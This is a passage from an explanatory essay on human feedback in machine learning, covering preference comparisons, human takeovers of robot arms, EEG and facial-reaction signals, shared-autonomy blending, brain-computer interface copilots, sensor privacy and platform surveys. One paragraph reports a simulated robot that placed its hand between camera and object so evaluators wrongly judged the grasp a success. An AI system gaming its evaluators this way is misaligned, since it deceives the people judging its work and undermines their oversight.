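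The difference matters when a trainer clicks "good" only for improvement. If the software treats each click as a reward to collect, a robot that alternates between bad and good performances gets a click every second round, while a robot that performs well every time soon gets none. COACH avoids this by treating clicks as reports of improvement, but it goes wrong with a trainer who praises every good round, because it takes the praise to mean that the robot keeps improving. The experiments that Jeon and colleagues cite, in which people judged a machine against their expectations, favour COACH's interpretation. Baraka and colleagues list both interpretations, along with a third that treats the rating as a target for the software to predict.

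These early methods also needed a lot of the trainer's time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that in the work by MacGlashan and colleagues, the machine learned only while the trainer was giving feedback. That is impractical for an Atari game that takes thousands of hours of play to learn. TAMER learned a model of the ratings, but in much simpler settings.

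### Comparing clips

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead, an approach developers later adapted to language models as RLHF. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called the two equal or said they could not compare them. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the agent on the model's scores. They assumed a tenth of the answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

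The contractors judged the agent while it was training, so they kept seeing its latest behaviour. This stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned scores. To save effort, the researchers trained several reward models and asked the contractors to judge the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this made the results worse.

For eight simulated robotics tasks, the researchers collected 700 comparisons per task, which took 35 minutes to an hour at three to five seconds each. Across the experiments with real people, contractors spent between half an hour and five hours per task and judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. This was enough for the agent to learn most of the tasks without access to their built-in scores. DeepMind (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to write a scoring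 rule for by hand, from about 900 pieces of feedback.

OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved of this because the flat picture did not show the gap. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped, just as they would not help with the clean error log that Lang and colleagues later modelled.

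### Taking over

With human-gated intervention, the person decides when to teach. They watch the machine and take control when it is about to fail or has got stuck. In HG-DAgger, which Michael Kelly and colleagues published in 2018, the machine then learns to copy what the person did during the takeover.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that trains a robot arm through trial and error and human corrections. An operator first steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which usually takes five minutes, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot begins to practise, receiving a reward only when the classifier detects success. The operator can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse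 and then hand control back. These corrections steer the robot towards promising movements, but the reward determines which ones it keeps.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with imitation (%) | Success with HIL-SERL (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95 | 100 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79 | 100 |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 41 | 100 |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 |
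| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2 | 100 |

Across all tasks, imitation succeeded in 49.7 per cent of trials and HIL-SERL in all of them. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt against 9.6 for imitation. In most tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, trained with the same number of practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions. Luo and colleagues measured intervention as the share of time steps in which the operator had control. This share fell to zero during training with HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger.

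The corrections were essential for some tasks and unnecessary for others. When the researchers replaced them with 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number, success fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard. It stayed at 100 per cent for flipping an object in a pan, a fast movement in which it is hard to intervene.

A perfect score in 100 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent. Luo and colleagues also write that they made the corrections themselves, so their results show what people who know the system well can teach. They gave long corrections at first and short ones later, and learned to leave the robot alone between specific corrections. A newcomer would have to discover or be told not to keep rescuing the robot with long takeovers that end in success. Luo and colleagues advise against this because it makes the software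 overestimate how well things were going.

Later studies test ways to get more from each correction. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares its method on five real tasks with an existing one that also uses corrections in trial-and-error learning. The new method averaged 82.5 per cent success, compared with 58.0 per cent for the existing one. People controlled 32.3 per cent of steps instead of 47.1 per cent, and training took 63 minutes instead of 81. On five other tasks, *UniIntervene* (2026) improved average success by 8.6 per cent over HIL-SERL with 57 per cent less human intervention.

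As its subtitle indicates, *UniIntervene* does this with "agentic intervention", in which software does some of the intervening. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains an agent to decide when to intervene and when to hand control back, and keeps the human override as an outer safety layer. This saves the operator work, but an operator who rarely has to step in gets less practice at noticing when they should.

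### When people step in

Researchers often develop these methods with simulated teachers, because people are slow and expensive. A common kind of simulated teacher steps in when the robot's current action is clearly worse than the best one available. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether people step in at the same point. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

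The researchers trained a reference program for each task and used it to estimate how good each action and situation was. The robot's actions were about as good when people stepped in as when they did not, but people tended to take over after the robot's prospects had stopped improving or had started to decline. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with a simulated teacher that followed this rule as with real people, although the researchers had tuned the simulated teacher on human data.

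So people who take over seem to respond to the trend more than to the last action. They may not rate in the same way, because a click takes less effort than a takeover, and someone with a rating button might react to single mistakes that they would otherwise let pass. But if ratings do follow the trend, software that links each click to the latest action will often pick the wrong action.

By the reference program's estimates, the participants' corrections were also worse than ordinary demonstrations. One plausible reason is that they had to start from whatever position the robot was already in. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality. It cites work in which a mismatch between the person's hand and the robot's at the moment of takeover made the robot's hand jump and worsened its later performance.

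Some of these "worse" corrections may not have been mistakes. At the same points in a task, the fully trained robot preferred different actions from the ones people had chosen, yet both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues think the people and the robot had settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. The reference program had learned only from whether the task succeeded, so its estimate could have counted a grasp from the right as an error even if the person had chosen it to keep clear of something fragile.

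Their own method, Q-OIL, uses corrections as hints by adding a bonus to the reward for steps under human control, which encourages the robot to explore what the person did. If the robot kept only one running estimate of future reward, the bonus would make the moments before a takeover look valuable, and the robot would learn to repeat the behaviour that had made the person step in. Q-OIL therefore keeps a second estimate without the bonus and uses it to value what follows each step. As people intervene less, the bonus has less influence.

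Four participants then taught simulated robots two tasks with each of six methods. Q-OIL did best, and the method from HIL-SERL failed to learn within the allotted number of steps. This does not contradict Luo and colleagues, who trained for longer and on other tasks. On a real arm, with one operator, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than the other methods', with almost 30 per cent less human effort. With two arms, the robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half of 30 attempts, while the robot trained with the best competing method never did. In a small sample of ten attempts, the Q-OIL robot also poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker seven times, compared with three for the competing method.

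### How the question affects the answer

Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, argue that the type of interaction determines what form the data takes and affects how well the person teaches. They measure the first effect by information gain, which is the machine's uncertainty before an answer minus its expected uncertainty afterwards.

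If the shelf-restocking robot in their example has to learn which of eight equally likely shelves an item belongs on, it starts with three bits of uncertainty. A person who shows it the right shelf removes all three. If the robot asks whether the item belongs on one of the first four shelves, the answer provides one bit. If it puts the item on a random shelf and asks whether that was right, the answer provides only about 0.54 bits on average, because it is usually no.

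Showing is the best way to teach by this measure, but the measure assumes that the teacher answers perfectly. If the teacher gets the four-shelf question wrong one time in five, the question yields only 0.28 bits. Error rates depend on the type of question because mental workload and ease of use affect how well people perform. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, report that people find it hard to rate behaviour consistently on an absolute scale. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people in some tasks, and no less useful for learning their preferences.

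Comparisons also limit people to the options they are shown. Cui and colleagues note that someone choosing between two bad grips can't tell the robot what a good one would be. Baraka and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps a person walk, whose wearer has to compare two uncomfortable gaits. Ruth would have the same trouble with two drafts that both refused the rent reduction. She could pick the politer one, but the software would record only that she preferred it to the other.

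Demonstrations avoid this if the teacher can do the task, but they take time. In *Res-HIL* (2026), collecting 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole and an hour for handling a cable. For tasks a person can't perform, such as controlling a robot's body through a backflip, comparisons may be the only practical choice.

### Showing the teacher what the machine has learned

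Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues note in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2022) that teachers make mistakes and have to adapt to a learner whose behaviour keeps changing. To adapt, teachers need to know what the learner has learned so far. Habibian and colleagues give the example of someone who shows a robot arm how to attach one leg of a chair, but does not know whether the robot can now attach the other legs or will break them. Watching the robot work reveals only part of what it has learned, and perhaps only after something has gone wrong.

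A machine can show its teacher what it has learned through the questions it asks. If a robot presents two possible movements that pick up an object in the same way but carry it to different places, the teacher can infer that it has learned the grip but is unsure about the destination. Habibian and colleagues describe a 2022 method that selects questions for this purpose, and other methods that pick options with obvious differences so that people can answer easily. In an experiment with leg exoskeletons by Tucker and colleagues (2020), participants tried each gait the machine proposed, so they could feel how the machine was adapting to them.

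Other systems show what they have learned more directly, for example by highlighting on a screen the places a robot has learned to reach. In their own study, Habibian and colleagues had participants guide a robot arm by hand while it conveyed what it was learning through several kinds of signal. They report that this feedback improved the interaction for both the people and the robot. Losey writes in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* that such feedback helps because teachers can concentrate on the parts of the task where the robot performs poorly. He also co-authored the review, so the two sources are not independent.

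The same idea would work for Ruth. Her assistant could show her two drafts that give the same date for the heating repair but differ on the rent. Unlike a single polished draft, the two together would show her that the assistant has not learned her position on rent reductions, and she could then state it.

Habibian and colleagues list greater trust in the robot among the benefits of such feedback, but this is a benefit only if the robot is trustworthy. A display can omit what matters, as the camera view did in OpenAI's grasping task, and a teacher who trusts the display may stop checking. Researchers could test whether teachers understand the robot by asking them to predict what it will do in a new situation and then letting it act. The review lists measuring people's understanding of a learning robot in real time as an open problem.

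### Success, effort and control

These experiments provide better evidence on causal power than on the other three conditions of control. When an operator takes over, the robot's behavior changes immediately. Corrections also change what the robot can do later, since without them HIL-SERL never learned to assemble the dashboard.

People's power to steer a machine through feedback has limits, because someone also has to define success. In HIL-SERL, whoever steers the arm to collect examples of success and failure decides what goal the robot will pursue, and later corrections mostly affect how it reaches that goal. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study worked from a task description that the researchers had written. A method that treats corrections as hints may produce a more capable robot but still discard the way a person wanted the job done. If the person wanted the robot to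 grasp an object from the other side, or more slowly, the success rate would not show whether it did.

Only the studies of robots that communicate their learning address epistemic access. In the others, a robot can have a high success rate even if its teacher has no idea why it works or where it will fail.

Researchers mostly assume that participants have self-control and fitting intentions. Participants teach one task, with no other work competing for their attention. Luo and colleagues measure success, speed and the share of time under human control, none of which would directly show whether the operator was paying attention. A low intervention rate can mean that the robot needs no help or that the operator has stopped paying attention. In their experiments, success rose as interventions fell, which suggests that the robot needed less help. A company that judged Ruth's assistant by how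 seldom she edited its drafts would need to know whether the drafts were good before it could tell which explanation applied.

Success rates and effort also don't show whether a person can later undo what they taught. HIL-SERL stores each correction twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience, and draws half of its training data from each store. If the demonstration store held 5,000 steps and the experience store held 50,000, the software would train on a step from a correction eleven times as often as on a step the robot took by itself. The reward can teach the robot to avoid a correction that leads to failure, but it keeps reinforcing one that succeeds in a way the person later regrets. Deleting the correction from both stores would not remove what the network had already learned. To test this directly, researchers could have people teach a robot to grasp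 from the left, tell them afterwards that this side is unsafe, and measure how much more teaching the robot needs before it stops grasping from that side.

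## Experiments with sensors that read the user

The people in those laboratory studies knew they were teaching a machine. A sensor can also collect information from someone busy with something else, such as reading, walking or watching a robot. In every case, the sensor records a movement or a signal from the body, a decoder sorts the recording into categories such as "left" or "mistake", software uses these categories to estimate what the person wants, and a machine acts on the estimate.

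Each link adds its own errors. A webcam loses track of the eyes when someone leans back, and a decoder can mistake a blink for brain activity. A genuine, correctly detected frown may have nothing to do with the robot. A machine can estimate the right goal but act on it too early. If each link worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about two-thirds of the time. The person usually sees only what the machine does, so they can't easily tell which link failed.

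### Commands and reactions

Some of these signals are commands. Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025), in *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, describe a person with paralysis who drove a vehicle remotely through an obstacle course. The person used a brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into instructions for a device, to move a cursor that set speed and steering. The final version added a click that brought the vehicle to a full stop. Using this version, the person drove through a simulated town with traffic as well as a control group without motor impairments.

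Other signals are reactions, such as a wince, a glance or the brain's response to a mistake, which occur whether or not the person wants to tell a machine anything. Jeon and colleagues' model of implicit choice can treat both kinds of signal as evidence of what someone prefers, but a person can hold back a command much more easily than a wince. Many signals fall in between. For example, people scroll down a page on purpose, but to read the text rather than to rate it.

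### Pushes on a robot arm

A robot arm gives way as soon as a person pushes it. Robots designed to work near people have traditionally treated the push as a disturbance and returned to their planned path afterwards. If such a robot carries a mug too high above a table, the person has to keep pressing the arm down until the mug arrives.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as information about what the robot should be doing. As in Jeon and colleagues' account of corrections, their software takes the push as a request for a whole new path. It then compares this pushed path with the planned one on features such as height above the table and adjusts the weight that the robot gives to each feature:

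new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature total on the pushed path − feature total on the planned path)

Suppose the robot starts with a weight of zero on height, so high and low paths score the same. A push lowers the total height along the path from 60 to 40. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is −0.2. High paths now score worse, so the robot plans a lower one for the rest of the trip.

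Ten people with technical backgrounds tested this on a real robot arm. They had to make the arm keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table and avoid a laptop. With the learning robot, they used less force, spent less time pushing and got closer to the desired path than with a robot that only gave way when pushed. Their agreement that the robot understood what they wanted, on a seven-point scale, was 5.1 for the learning robot and 1.7 for the other.

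Participants did not get better at anticipating the robot. When asked whether it was easy to predict how the arm would respond to corrections, they gave the learning robot 4.7 and the other 4.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant thought that a hard enough push sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode". Participants felt understood by the learning robot but had no better understanding of how it behaved, so they gained causal power without a matching gain in epistemic access.

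The experimenters also chose the goals. They showed participants the correct path beforehand, because they had no other way to measure success, and told the software which two features could matter in each task. Outside the laboratory, a person who presses a mug down may also nudge it towards the laptop by accident, and the software could learn that they want it there. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues later made learning more efficient by reducing such unintended lessons (*Physical Interaction as Communication*, 2021).

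### Brain signals that follow a noticed error

When someone notices a mistake, their own or another's, their brain produces a characteristic electrical pattern called an error-related potential, typically detectable within half a second. People produce it without training, and researchers can record it with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp.

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, used a person's brain activity to correct a robot. A participant wearing a cap with 48 electrodes sat half a metre from the robot, and a light showed which of two objects the robot should choose. The robot moved its arm sideways towards one of them. Software analysed the next 800 milliseconds of brain activity, and if it detected an error signal, the robot switched to the other object.

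Only one of the twelve participants had used an EEG system before. Seven watched the robot without being able to influence it, and the other five could influence it. The researchers excluded one of those five because he was meditating. When they analysed the remaining four participants' recordings afterwards, the software classified 64 per cent of trials correctly, compared with 56 per cent by chance. It did worse live, when it had fewer examples to learn from.

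In the sessions where people could influence the robot, the researchers had programmed it to choose correctly 70 per cent of the time. With only two objects, the robot ends up with the right one exactly when the software classifies the trial correctly. At 64 per cent accuracy, the robot would have chosen correctly more often by ignoring the brain signals. Raw accuracy is a harsh test here, because the researchers had set the detector to miss few errors and accepted more false alarms, reasoning that a missed error could injure someone.

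Their more promising result was a second error signal, about twice as large as the first, which participants' brains produced when the robot misread them. In trials where the robot had initially chosen correctly, software could classify this second signal with 86.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.4 per cent by chance. The researchers showed this only in recordings and did not use the signal to steer the robot. If it works in real time, people could object to the machine's interpretation of them as well as to its choice.

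Error signals can also retrain a decoder. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, describes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues used error signals to update the decoder as ten participants' brain signals changed. Accuracy rose by about 20 per cent over six hours.

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

The laboratory robot made far more mistakes than anyone would accept from a working one, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. If a robot erred in 50 of 1,000 actions, a detector that was right 80 per cent of the time for both errors and correct actions would catch 40 of the errors. It would also raise false alarms after 190 of the 950 correct actions, so only 40 of its 230 alarms, or 17 per cent, would be true.

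| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robot made an error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Robot acted correctly | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

If the robot has two options and switches whenever there is an alarm, it fixes 40 errors and creates 190, so it makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 actions instead of 50. If it stops and asks instead, the person has to answer 230 questions, most of them about correct actions, and may start to answer them without reading.

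The same detector would do well with a robot that erred half the time, because 400 of its 500 alarms would be true. As robots improve, a detector must improve too to remain useful. When a robot makes 50 errors in 1,000 actions and the detector catches 40 of them, it must raise false alarms after no more than about 4 per cent of correct actions for at least half of its alarms to be true. The same calculation applies to detectors that rely on a frown, a raised heart rate or a second look.

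### Facial reactions

Facial expressions are easier to record than brain signals because they only require a camera, but they are harder to interpret. A smile can express satisfaction or frustration. People also react to an event late, or before it happens if they expect it.

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a machine could learn from people's faces. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained six points for picking up a passenger, lost one for hitting a roadblock and lost five for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, because they wanted reactions that weren't meant to teach the machine. A neural network then learned to use their facial expressions and head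 movements to predict what had just happened to the taxi.

Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the faces alongside a disguised version of the game and guessed which objects were good or bad. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so reliably. The network also did better than chance on the episodes the researchers had held back for testing.

In a live test, ten new people watched the taxi while it updated its estimate of what they valued. In nine sessions it scored better than a taxi that moved at random, which is a weak baseline because such a taxi can hit parked cars. In seven, it ended up favouring an estimate that would lead to the best behaviour. The researchers call this evaluation preliminary, but it shows that the method can work on people whose faces the network has never seen.

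They then applied the network to videos of people watching a robot sort cans into a recycling bin. Averaged over viewers, its ranking of eight robot movements correlated fairly well with the true ranking (0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1). The viewers had also supplied some of the training data, and they sat in an isolated room with nothing to watch except the robot. Expressions would be much harder to interpret if people were doing other things near the robot, since a frown might be a reaction to something on their phone.

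### Mouse movements and gaze

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI assistant users ever click a feedback button. They therefore tested whether a reward model could learn from how people read, using ordinary webcams to estimate where readers were looking.

Fifty-nine online workers chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked language models questions. In the main condition, each worker saw answers from two models side by side and said which was better. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and an estimate of where the worker was looking. The researchers used these records to calculate how long each worker spent on each answer, how far down they read and where their attention was at different moments. They trained a random forest, a method that combines many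 decision trees, to predict the workers' choices.

| What the model used | Choices predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---:|
| Text of the question and answers | 55.5 |
| Behaviour and text length, without mouse | 60.9 |
| Behaviour and text length, without gaze | 62.7 |
| Behaviour and text length, with both | 64.2 |

Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. On 695 comparisons, the increase from 55.5 to 64.2 per cent means about 60 more correct predictions. The real gain may be smaller, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. This tends to inflate accuracy. Without that selection, the random forest reached 60.7 per cent.

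Mouse movements were most informative for long answers, because workers had to move the mouse onto the text to scroll. Workers also tended to read further into an answer they liked, but someone may also read to the end because an answer is confusing or contains an alarming claim. The nine seconds that Ruth spent on her letter could likewise have several explanations.

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models by direct preference optimisation. Another language model scored their answers from 1 to 10. Training on text-only predictions raised the average score by 0.12, while training on predictions that also used mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, probably because the webcam data was noisy. In a check on 30 questions, human raters also preferred one of the models after it was trained on predictions that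 used both mouse and gaze data, but they agreed with each other only weakly.

Training on the workers' own stated choices raised the score by only 0.11. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method, which could give extra weight to confident predictions but had no measure of confidence for the stated choices. The result therefore doesn't show that mouse data reveals what people want better than they can say it. It also depends on what the judging model scores highly. A developer who relied on the result could conclude that asking people is unnecessary, even though the predictor learned about preferences entirely from people who had been asked.

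### Energy use and the wearer's choice

Tuning a device to an accurate body measure can still produce a result the person wouldn't choose. Work on exoskeletons shows this, because researchers have tuned the same kind of device both to body measures and to the wearer's own choices.

In 2017 Juanjuan Zhang and colleagues tuned an ankle exoskeleton to reduce the energy a person uses to walk. The wearer just walked while software tried different patterns of assistance, estimated energy use from the wearer's breathing and used the best patterns to generate the next ones. Across eleven people, the patterns it found cut energy use by an average of 24 per cent compared with wearing the device while it gave no assistance.

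In a study published in 2022, Kimberly Ingraham and colleagues let 24 people adjust the strength and timing of the push a wearable device gave their ankles until it felt right. Preferences varied between people, but the wearers could find similar settings again when they repeated the search, so their choices were not just random.

The two experiments used different people and devices, so they can't show how far a given wearer's favourite setting is from the one that uses the least energy. But the two may differ. A wearer may accept a slightly more tiring walk because it feels steadier, and software that measures only breathing would override that choice. A developer could combine the approaches by letting the wearer pick from several settings that save energy, as long as the wearer can also reject them all.

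### How shared autonomy blends two sets of commands

In shared autonomy, a machine combines a person's commands with its own estimate of their goal. This helps most when the commands are slow or noisy, such as those from a joystick that moves in fewer directions than the robot arm it controls, or from brain signals recorded through the skull.

The machine first lists the possible goals, such as the objects on a table. It then updates the odds of each goal as the person moves:

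new odds of cup over phone = old odds × (chance of this movement if the goal is the cup / chance of this movement if it is the phone)

Suppose a person steers a gripper left, towards the cup, and the machine starts with even odds that the person wants it. If each small movement is twice as likely from someone who wants the cup as from someone who doesn't, three movements raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent.

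The next step is to decide how much to help. A common approach, which Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out in 2013 as policy blending, gives each side a weight:

actual movement = (1 − w) × person's command + w × machine's command

The weight w can grow with the machine's confidence. In a method that Shervin Javdani and colleagues published in 2015, the machine chooses the movement that works best on average over all the goals that are still plausible, so it can help someone reach forward before it has identified which object they want.

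Blending causes trouble when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the person now wants the phone and steers right at 5 centimetres per second, while the machine steers left towards the cup at the same speed. If w is 0.7, the gripper's velocity is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 5 = −2, so it moves left at 2 centimetres per second, away from the phone, despite the person's full command to the right.

If every movement to the right is twice as likely from someone who wants the phone, the person needs three such movements to bring the odds back to even. Keeping w below 0.5 would let the person's direction win whenever the two commands are equally strong, but that limit takes help away from the people who need it most. If someone's commands are very noisy, a high w may be the only way they can reach anything, and the noise also makes it harder to show the machine that it has the wrong goal.

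### Brain-computer interfaces with AI copilots

Lee and colleagues (2025) tested shared autonomy with EEG in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. Four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down, moved a cursor to targets on a screen and used a robotic arm to move blocks on a table, according to UCLA's account of the study, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (UCLA Samueli, 2025).

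Participants gave the commands deliberately. The paralysed participant, for example, tried to move his legs, and the decoder turned the resulting brain activity into directions. Since people look where they want to go, a decoder could easily learn to rely on electrical traces of eye movement instead. The researchers therefore trained it on a task in which a prompt such as "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight positions, so that eye movements did not indicate the right command. They then checked whether the trained decoder held information about the prompt's position, and could not recover the position consistently better than chance.

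Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) reports that the paralysed participant did almost four times as well at the cursor task with AI assistance. In the arm task, a camera and a vision model located the blocks and the crosses where they could be placed. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block or cross, it picked up or put down the block automatically. In a test with one block at a time, all four participants succeeded more often with the AI copilot than when they had to control picking up and putting down the block themselves.

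| Participant | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

With the copilot, the paralysed participant also moved four blocks in a prescribed order in about six and a half minutes, a task he could not do at all without it. He still failed in 22 of the 32 single-block trials with its help.

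Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the approach helps users "without taking control away". He also cautions that it involved only one patient and that the tasks were not meant to simulate daily life. His claim about control is partly right. The participants decided where to steer the arm, but the system made other decisions. The arm began to pick up a block whenever it came close to one, so a user could not hover over a block while deciding. The vision model detected only small cubes and crosses, and users had no way to direct the system to set a block down halfway between two crosses.

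The study's supplement also describes what happened when the software misjudged the goal. In four of the paralysed participant's seven trials with four blocks, the arm acted only if the nearby block or cross also scored highest on a formula that included the direction of his commands. Twice the arm reached a cross but failed to put the block down, with delays of about 18 and 11 seconds. Once it picked up the wrong block.

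These errors did little harm, because users in this task could pick up a misplaced block and try again. The blocks were at least 12 centimetres apart, so the arm was rarely close to two at once. On a crowded bedside table, the same rule could make the arm grab a glass on the way to a phone. Users would need a way to cancel a grasp before it starts, and the cancel command would have to pass through the same noisy decoder as their other commands.

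Meunier, Žák and colleagues (2024), in *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface*, leave more of the work to the machine. The user supplies a high-level intention through EEG, and a pre-trained AI agent works out the details. They demonstrate this with conversation and hope to reach people with cognitive impairments, whom conventional interfaces often exclude. But in conversation the agent's choices include the wording, so someone who means to decline an invitation may sound colder than they intended, and a listener would take the words as theirs. Users would have more control if they could read the sentence and reject it, but some of the intended users may find that difficult.

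### Consent, privacy and people without other controls

People can refuse to give a command, but to withhold a reaction they have to avoid the sensor or suppress what their face and body do. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to record reactions to adverts or political messages without consent, infer beliefs about sensitive topics and make the messages more persuasive. In their study, participants agreed to take part and the researchers debriefed them afterwards. The researchers could not tell participants in advance what the recordings were for without losing the spontaneous reactions they wanted to study, and a company that sold such a system would have the same reason to tell users little.

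Chang and colleagues did not record video, and they anonymized the workers' data before releasing it. They worry that their results will encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without permission. A website can log mouse movements without a camera or any visible sign, so a user who covers the webcam may still provide most of the useful signal.

Sensors also collect more data than their task requires. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues recorded from 48 electrodes but based their decisions on only nine, and they note that the full set also captures other cognitive processes. If an interface for steering a cursor stores the raw signals, whoever holds them could later search them for reactions the user never meant to share. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay on neural interfaces, argues that AI could restore autonomy to people with otherwise intractable conditions, but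 that without care "we could forfeit sovereignty over the mind".

The strongest reply to these worries is that some people can't use a keyboard, a voice command or a button. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), one of the copilot study's researchers says that a wearable system could let paralysed people do daily tasks that now require constant help from caregivers. For people who can't use other controls, refusing the sensor may mean having no direct say at all, and it would be perverse to protect their privacy by leaving them dependent on someone else's guesses.

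That argument supports reading a user's commands better than it supports reading his reactions. The paralysed participant needed the decoder to recognise when he was trying to move a leg, but that need doesn't justify recording his facial expressions during an advert. His dependence also makes consent harder to withdraw, because a user who objects to a new data policy may lose the use of an arm. A provider could make refusal easier by keeping the arm working for users who don't share their recordings.

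Sensors don't work for everyone, either. Lee and colleagues tested two more people with paraplegia for one day each but could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. They think other movements or mental tasks might have worked, though finding them could take many sessions. Cui and colleagues expect a similar problem with facial expressions, since a network may misread the faces of people from groups that are rare in its training data. They suggest training the network on the individual user, which would probably make it more accurate but would require more recordings of that person's face.

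If a person can send even one reliable command, designers can reserve it for the actions that matter most, as Zou and colleagues did with the click that stops the vehicle. An uncertain reaction could then slow the machine or make it request confirmation, without reversing the person's choice. A false alarm would still cause a delay, but it would not send the arm to the wrong object.

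## Surveys and what they change in deployed systems

People can usually ignore a survey without losing anything, which makes it easier to refuse than a sensor. When Ruth gave her assistant four out of five at the end of the month, she answered on purpose and knew the company would read the rating as an evaluation. But her answer could change the assistant only if the company had a way to act on it.

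Companies use surveys to find out whether users were satisfied, what they want a system to do, and which rules the public thinks it should follow. Software often uses the satisfaction answers to adjust the system automatically, while staff more often read the answers about wishes and rules and decide what to do. Much of the evidence comes from video and social media platforms, whose systems choose what to show people rather than carry out tasks for them, but an assistant's developer could use survey answers in the same ways.

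### From a few answers to a score for everyone

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most viewings never get a rating, so the company has trained a model on the survey answers to predict how other viewers would have rated what they watched. It keeps some answers out of the training data to check the model's predictions.

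The predictions help decide which videos people see. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. They explain that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of predictions, often with hundreds of further adjustments. A much simplified version might be:

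score = predicted chance of a click + w × predicted chance of a satisfied answer

Suppose a platform scores each video by adding its chance of a click to w times its chance of satisfying the viewer, where w is a weight the company chooses. Video A has a 30 per cent chance of a click and a 50 per cent chance of satisfying the viewer, while video B has chances of 20 and 80 per cent. If w is 0.2, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.36, so the platform shows A first. If w is 0.5, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.60, so it shows B first. The company can therefore change the ranking even when viewers' survey answers stay the same.

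The company can also set the survey answers aside. YouTube writes that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it does not want to recommend them. It has human evaluators judge whether such videos are misleading or harmful, trains software to copy their judgements, and demotes the videos the software flags. YouTube has good reason to do this, since a viewer's satisfaction doesn't show whether a video is true, but it means that viewers' ratings count only within limits the company sets.

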